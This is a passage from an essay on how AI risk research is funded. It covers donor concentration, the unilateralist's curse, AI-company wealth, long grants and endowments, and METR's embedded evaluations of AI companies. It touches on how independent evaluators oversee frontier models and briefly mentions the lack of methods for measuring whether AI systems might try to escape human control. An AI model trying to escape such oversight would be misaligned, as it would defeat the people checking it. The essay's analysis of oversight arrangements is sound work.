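In the same discussion, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had held back attempts to bring in more donors. It had refused to pay for his work on the software behind the S-process and Lightspeed, and he said its staff had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. One reader thought the refusal made sense because Tallinn was already paying for these schemes and a donor who depends on Open Philanthropy's money is hardly independent of it. Habryka replied that he had asked for money to develop the software, not to make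 grants, and that the aim was to attract donors other than Tallinn. He agreed that the refusal was not unreasonable but thought the discouragement had done more damage, though he had picked it up mostly in casual conversations.

Moskovitz was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. Another reader pointed out that a nonprofit that receives $200,000 for work costing $200,000 has nothing left for finding new donors, whereas a growing company may spend a fifth of its budget or more on sales.

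A second donor makes a grantee less likely to lose all its income but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each donor has an independent 5% chance of disappearing in a given year. With one donor, a group has a 5% chance of losing everything. With two equal donors, that falls to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least half its income rises to almost 10%. Any group that could survive on half its budget is better off with two donors.

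### More chances for good and bad projects

Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of backing a sound but unpopular project. If there are ten funders who decide independently instead of just one, the chance that at least one backs the project rises from 20% to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Having more funders also makes harmful projects more likely to get money. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good idea, the chance that it gets funded rises from 5% with one funder to 40% with ten. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group, and is also the most likely to have overlooked a danger.

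| Arrangement | Sound project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 5% |
| Two independent funders | 36% | 10% |
| Five independent funders | 67% | 23% |
| Ten independent funders | 89% | 40% |
| Ten funders who all follow one adviser half the time | 55% | 23% |
| Ten independent funders, at least two of whom must agree | 62% | 9% |

Whether ten funders are better than one depends on how much harm the harmful projects do. Going from one funder to ten raises a sound project's chance of being funded by 69 percentage points and a harmful one's by 35. If the two kinds are equally common, the change is worthwhile as long as a harmful project does less than about twice as much damage as a sound one does good. If only one proposal in eleven is harmful, that limit rises to almost 20 times. A historical study of technology policy is well within that limit, but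 an experiment that gives an AI system dangerous abilities may not be.

Shared opinions among funders reduce both effects. If all ten funders ask the same adviser and follow the advice half the time, the sound project's chance of being funded falls from 89% to 55% and the harmful one's from 40% to 23%. The effect would be similar if funders hired from one another, relied on the same star ratings or socialised in the same circles. A field can therefore gain several new foundations without giving its dissenters many new chances, though it would also be safer from reckless grants than if those foundations decided independently.

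Bostrom and colleagues proposed that each member of a group of independent deciders should give weight to what the others think before acting. Lewars similarly concluded that a few funders who compare notes can talk one another out of a mistake, an advantage a lone funder lacks. This remedy is awkward for heterodox research, because a funder who defers to the majority will drop the projects that only a minority likes.

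Requiring two funders to agree looks much better in the table, with a 62% chance of funding for the sound project and 9% for the harmful one. This works only because funders in this example can usually tell the two apart. If they disliked the sound project as much as the harmful one, each would have a 9% chance. The rule therefore makes most sense for experiments and other work that could be dangerous, while single funders should remain free to pay for critiques and forecasts.

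Matching pledges resemble this rule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered them in 2025 partly to bring in other donors, and MIRI had to raise a dollar elsewhere for each dollar it claimed from the fund. This helps a dissenter with many supporters, but not someone whose view is so unpopular that nobody else will donate. Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges no special weight.

### New money from the AI companies

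Much of the new money that could end Coefficient's dominance would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together held about $370 billion intended for charity. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains that giving away 10% of that each year would be $37 billion. Berger puts the annual figure at roughly $40 billion, which he says is less than a tenth of American giving.

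These sums cover every cause and depend on both companies going public. Even so, 1% of the $37 billion would provide $370 million a year for AI risk, almost half of what all funders other than Coefficient expect to give in 2026.

The new donors' fortunes would rise and fall together. If the shares lost half their value, the $37 billion would shrink to $18.5 billion, and in a group with five donors from the same two companies, all five would lose money at once. TNW points out that the budget for examining AI companies would then shrink just when the case for examining them might be growing. A crash could also come because AI was changing the economy more slowly than investors had hoped. The researchers who had predicted that would then be looking for grants when less money was available.

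A shared source of wealth also affects which projects donors find attractive. Someone who holds Anthropic shares can fund research that makes its models safer without losing money. But a successful campaign to halt the development of such models could wipe out most of what the donor had planned to give away. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, so their charities would lose more than they would, but people can be as reluctant to lose money they plan to give away as money they plan to keep. Donors can remove the financial conflict by selling their shares before they choose grants.

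They would find it harder to give up the beliefs that led them to join a leading AI company. People who join one rarely believe that safety researchers should refuse to work with such companies. Lewars imagined a separate foundation for each of Anthropic's founders. These would be formally independent, but the founders are long-standing colleagues who made the same bet, so they might act almost as a single decider on whether to work with AI companies. On other questions they could disagree a great deal. Some of the thousands of people who work at these companies are critical of their employers, and a few may well fund research that their colleagues dislike.

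Donors and deciders are also starting to overlap. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI laboratories, and in 2026 it planned to ask such people to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. *Who we'd like as regrantors* first lists Joel Becker, who paid for Long's five weeks and now works at Anthropic. Laboratory employees know the research well but are poorly placed to fund a study that might embarrass their employer, especially when Manifund publishes their names.

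The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026. Its early grants went mostly to other causes, including $40.5 million for 208 American community groups, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Berger told Semafor that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but that its interests overlap substantially with the OpenAI Foundation's. The two organisations exchange information, and the OpenAI Foundation has hired one of his senior colleagues. These ties should prevent some wasted effort, but they also make the two funders' judgements less independent.

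A company can pay for research without choosing it. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, to which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or 21%. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and announced 60 grantees. This puts a public body between the company and the researcher, though AI companies are glad to see alignment studied. A critic who wants the companies to stop developing AI would need a similar fund with a wider remit.

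### Somewhere else to apply

Divided budgets can pay salaries through general support of the kind MIRI received from Tallinn's fund. A typical regrant covers a few weeks or months, enough to begin a project such as Long's but not to continue it. Both change which grants are made without anyone first having to persuade the main funder that it was wrong.

Evaluators and regrantors make their own choices, but the donor picks them and can give them less money next time. Suppose a grantee publishes something that Tallinn thinks is mistaken. Even without meaning to punish the grantee, Tallinn may lose some trust in the evaluator who recommended the work and give that person a smaller share of the next round. An evaluator who expects this could grow more cautious, and the grantee might never learn why the money stopped.

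Separate donors offer better protection at that point, because a researcher who loses one can apply to another that had no part in the decision. For someone who thinks AI is dangerous but that the danger is further off than most funders believe, Tallinn, Longview and a few newly rich engineers may be different enough. A critic of the AI companies needs donors whose money doesn't come from those companies. The largest such source identified so far is Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, which has promised an average of $100 million a year for a much broader set of concerns about AI. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026.

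## Long grants, endowments and the right to publish

Researchers who lose a grant can turn to a second donor only if they find one before the salaries stop. Long grants, endowments and guaranteed publication rights protect researchers before a grant is lost, by limiting what a funder can do after it has given the money. Researchers with this protection can reach a conclusion the funder dislikes and still have an income the following year.

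### Five years with permission to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, supports biomedical scientists at their own universities. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time and let them change research direction freely. Its first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who failed a review got about two more years of funding to wind down their work. Most of their peers depended on NIH grants, which lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and were hard to renew if the project failed.

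Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared changes in output over time between 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of a Hughes appointment, and gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher estimated chance.

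The appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more failures, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than any of their earlier papers. The keywords describing their research moved further from their previous topics. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra failures as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, since if the charity had merely picked rising stars, only their successes would have increased.

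That sign is weaker than it looks, because if total output rose by 39% and failures by 35%, the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The more striking result is that the share that became highly cited rose by about 41% (1.96/1.39). Hughes investigators also received more money and prestige than most of their peers, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the longer and more forgiving terms. The selection committee may also have noticed promise that publication records didn't reveal.

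These scientists were all highly successful already, and the study measured success by citations, which heterodox work may not attract for years. The charity also had no strategy that its investigators' findings could contradict. It tolerated failed experiments, but a dissenter in AI risk needs a funder that will tolerate a successful study concluding that the funder is wrong.

### What each arrangement prevents

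| Arrangement | What the funder can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Refuse one project within a grantee's programme | Drop the whole organisation at renewal |
| Long grant | Stop the money soon after an unwelcome result | Decline to renew |
| Notice or exit grant | Leave without warning | Leave |
| Cap on one donor's share | Become a grantee's only lifeline | Cause a serious loss by leaving |
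| Written promise not to punish criticism | Retaliate openly | Give another reason for a refusal |
| Endowment | Take back the income | Influence the trustees, if the deed allows it |
| Tenure | Get a professor dismissed for their views | Refuse to pay for assistants and equipment |
| Right to publish | Suppress a report | Refuse the next contract |

Longer grants protect researchers by making funding decisions less frequent. A researcher on one-year grants publishes every paper within a year of the next decision, while a researcher on a five-year grant who publishes at a steady pace publishes only a fifth of their work that close to one.

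Coefficient Giving's big grants to Epoch AI and Redwood run for three and two years respectively. Those terms are shorter than the Hughes appointments but much longer than a typical Manifund regrant, which covers a few weeks or months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes new decisions in each round. None of the large AI risk funders appears to publish a general promise to give grantees notice or a final grant when it ends support.

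General support has a drawback for groups with one controversial project among many. The funder can't veto that project but may feel responsible for it, as Moskovitz did for the work he funded, and may then refuse to renew any of the group's funding. Such a group might be safer with several project grants, so that a donor who dislikes one project can drop it and keep funding the others.

Exit grants give a field time to find other donors. When Open Philanthropy ended its criminal justice programme in 2021, it committed $50 million over three and a half years to Just Impact, a new organisation led by the programme's former head. MacArthur's last nuclear grants served a similar purpose. A funder could also promise in advance to give a final year of money to any grantee it drops for a reason other than fraud. That would be easier to enforce than a promise not to punish criticism, because the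 grantee wouldn't have to prove why the funder had dropped it.

A cap on one donor's share could do a lot of damage in a field with few other donors, even though it looks like the most direct remedy for dominance. If Coefficient had paid no more than half of any grantee's budget in 2025, it could have given at most $154 million, as much as all the other funders together. The field's philanthropic income would have fallen from $554 million to $308 million unless those funders had given more. Heterodox groups would probably have suffered most, since they have the most trouble raising the other half. A cap would be safer if the donor phased it in over several years while helping grantees find new supporters.

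### Endowments and professorships

An endowed group doesn't depend on its donor to renew its funding, because it invests the gift and spends a fixed share each year. At a 4% payout, a $25 million endowment provides $1 million a year, which might support about five researchers at $200,000 each.

Funding a group for a fixed period costs much less than endowing it permanently. If the money earns 4% a year, about $8.1 million is enough to pay $1 million at the end of each year for ten years, after which nothing remains. A funder could support three groups for a decade with the money needed to endow one.

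A funder that expects AI to transform the world within a few years will find long grants and endowments hard to justify, because the endowed group would spend only $3 million of its $25 million in the first three years. But the funder could think of the endowment as insurance against being wrong about the timing. If transformative AI takes decades, the researchers who disagreed with the funder's forecast will still be at work.

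Endowments give independence only if donors give up control. In 2018 George Mason University in Virginia released old gift agreements that had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a role in choosing and evaluating some of its professors. The endowment's investments matter too, because a group that criticises AI companies while relying on their shares for funding would have the same conflict of interest as a donor who owns those shares.

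Tenure protects individual academics from dismissal except for serious cause, such as misconduct, or in a financial emergency. American professors won this protection partly because of a dominant donor's actions. In 1900 Jane Stanford, who had founded Stanford University with her late husband and controlled its money, forced out the economist Edward Ross over his political speeches. The philosopher Arthur Lovejoy resigned in protest and later helped found the association that wrote the standard American rules on tenure. Ross had, among other things, called for the exclusion of Asian immigrants, and a rule strong enough to protect dissenters from a donor would have protected him too.

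Some of the best-known dissenters on AI risk have university posts. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton and Thorstad teaches philosophy at Vanderbilt, so neither needs Coefficient's approval to keep publishing. But a university salary doesn't pay for a research team or large amounts of computing power, so it suits dissenters who make arguments better than those who need to run costly experiments.

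A university can also end the work. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, depended on fixed-term contracts. The philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020 and closed it in April 2024.

### Two sponsors who distrusted each other

Researchers' right to publish is strongest when a funder gives up control over publication before anyone knows the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers did this in 1980, when they set up the Health Effects Institute to study the effects of exhaust fumes. Neither side believed the other's research. They have traditionally shared the cost of the core programme about equally, but neither chooses the studies.

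The institute has an independent board, whose first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom Richard Nixon had ordered fired. Two committees of scientists work under the board. The research committee selects and oversees studies. The review committee, which takes no part in that work, assesses the final reports. This separation matters because people who have chosen a study and followed it for years may be reluctant to find fault with it. The institute publishes the report and the review committee's commentary together, whether or not the results suit the sponsors.

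The hardest test of the arrangement was a dispute over two studies of fine particles, the specks of soot and other matter that people breathe deep into their lungs. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed about 8,000 adults and reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study of more than 500,000 people enrolled by the American Cancer Society found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied on both when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard didn't want to hand it over because it had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent check instead.

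A panel of experts chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, recalculated the results and then tried many other ways of analysing the data. In 2000 the team reported differences of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original figures. They also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also linked to deaths, and allowing for it weakened the link with particles.

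The result was costly for the vehicle makers, but they continued to fund the institute. The result didn't end the political dispute. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed a rule to restrict its use of studies whose raw data were not public. Critics believed the rule was aimed at these two studies.

The EPA and the vehicle makers were both powerful, wanted different answers and needed research that the other side would accept. AI risk research has no comparable pair of sponsors. Coefficient could look for such an opponent in Humanity AI, whose members include critics of Coefficient's priorities. The two could pay equally for an institute that studied how quickly AI is replacing jobs. It would settle only questions that both sponsors wanted answered, so a dissenter whose question interested neither would still need other funding.

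### Evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator can depend on an AI company without taking its money, because only the company can give access to its unreleased models and internal records. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. Its published list of supporters includes Longview, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient or Good Ventures. So a group in this field can apparently find many donors without the dominant funder, at least if its work appeals widely.

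METR's terms with the companies have improved within a year. Under some earlier agreements, it had to submit reports for approval.

| Arrangement | Can the company block a report? | What else can the company do? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw without public notice | Redact or anonymise its non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Require redactions, which METR may disclose |
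| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | No | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's team as having access like an employee's. The company compares the evaluators to examiners stationed in banks, and gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI set out its terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A request to delay publication is milder than a veto, but a warning about a model may be of little use once the company has replaced it.

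METR has used its freedom to disagree. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research had not adequately supported its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

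Redactions did more to limit what readers could learn. Anthropic calls its power to redact narrow, but in the November assessments that power covered any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's concern, a reasonable one, was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but outsiders still had to take the conclusions largely on trust.

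Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this is a serious loss. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but was writing personally, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because accountants agree on what counts as a correct set of books. Without such standards, other researchers need the evidence to judge whether the evaluator is right. This is especially true for heterodox researchers, who may accept a report's facts but reject its interpretation.

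METR has also been unusually frank about its own caution. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's work relies on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR allowed companies to leave silently and objected to redactions only in fairly serious cases. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Any careful writer might have left those out, so it is hard to say how much was self-censorship. METR stood by its conclusions.

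The option to leave silently is a bigger problem, because a company that expects a bad report can keep anyone from reading it by withdrawing. All four companies stayed in, so the option did no visible harm in the pilot. Future agreements could require an evaluator to announce when a company withdraws, even if the evaluator can't give the reason.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further, arguing that the arrangement can't restrain Anthropic at all because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't expel a government examiner. Gyges also notes that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its own staff have close social ties to them, as METR has disclosed. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR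 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the six employees with equipment and workspace.

METR's November review, which came after Gyges wrote, counts against the idea that such ties prevent public disagreement. But the disagreement was moderate, and the people involved largely share a view of the risks. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would keep the evaluators in its offices if they concluded that it should stop training more powerful models.

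### Who gets protected

Researchers with secure positions may do less. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, studied academics who had passed through the top 50 American economics and finance departments. Both the number of their papers and the share that became highly cited peaked around the time they got tenure, then fell for a decade. They also published more poorly cited papers after tenure. Some of the decline may come from age or other duties, but these findings give little support to the hope that security makes people bolder.

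The Hughes investigators did better, and one difference is that they still faced a review every few years. That is an argument for long renewable grants over permanent posts, but reviews also expose dissenters to the funder's judgement, from which they need protection. Outside reviewers could instead decide on renewals, judging only the quality of the work.

Long commitments also leave less money for newcomers. A funder that spends $100 million a year, all of it through five-year grants, can reallocate only about $20 million each year. If the other $80 million supports well-known people with conventional views, they may become so eminent that their presence keeps outsiders away, as seems to have happened in subfields of biology.

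Long grants and endowments do better than any prize or essay contest on the first of the four questions, pay, because they can cover salaries for years. They do badly on the second because the funder normally chooses whom to protect. A funder about to give up control for five years, or for good, has reason to be more selective than usual and to prefer people it already trusts. The Hughes charity chose scientists with excellent records, which a young researcher with an unpopular theory is unlikely to have.

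These protections don't make a funder change its other grants or its strategy either. Publication rights come closest, as Anthropic's expected revision of its report suggests. The fourth question is whether support survives results the funder dislikes. An endowment gives the strongest protection here, and a five-year grant gives strong protection until its last year. A right to publish protects the report but not the evaluator's access to the company afterwards.
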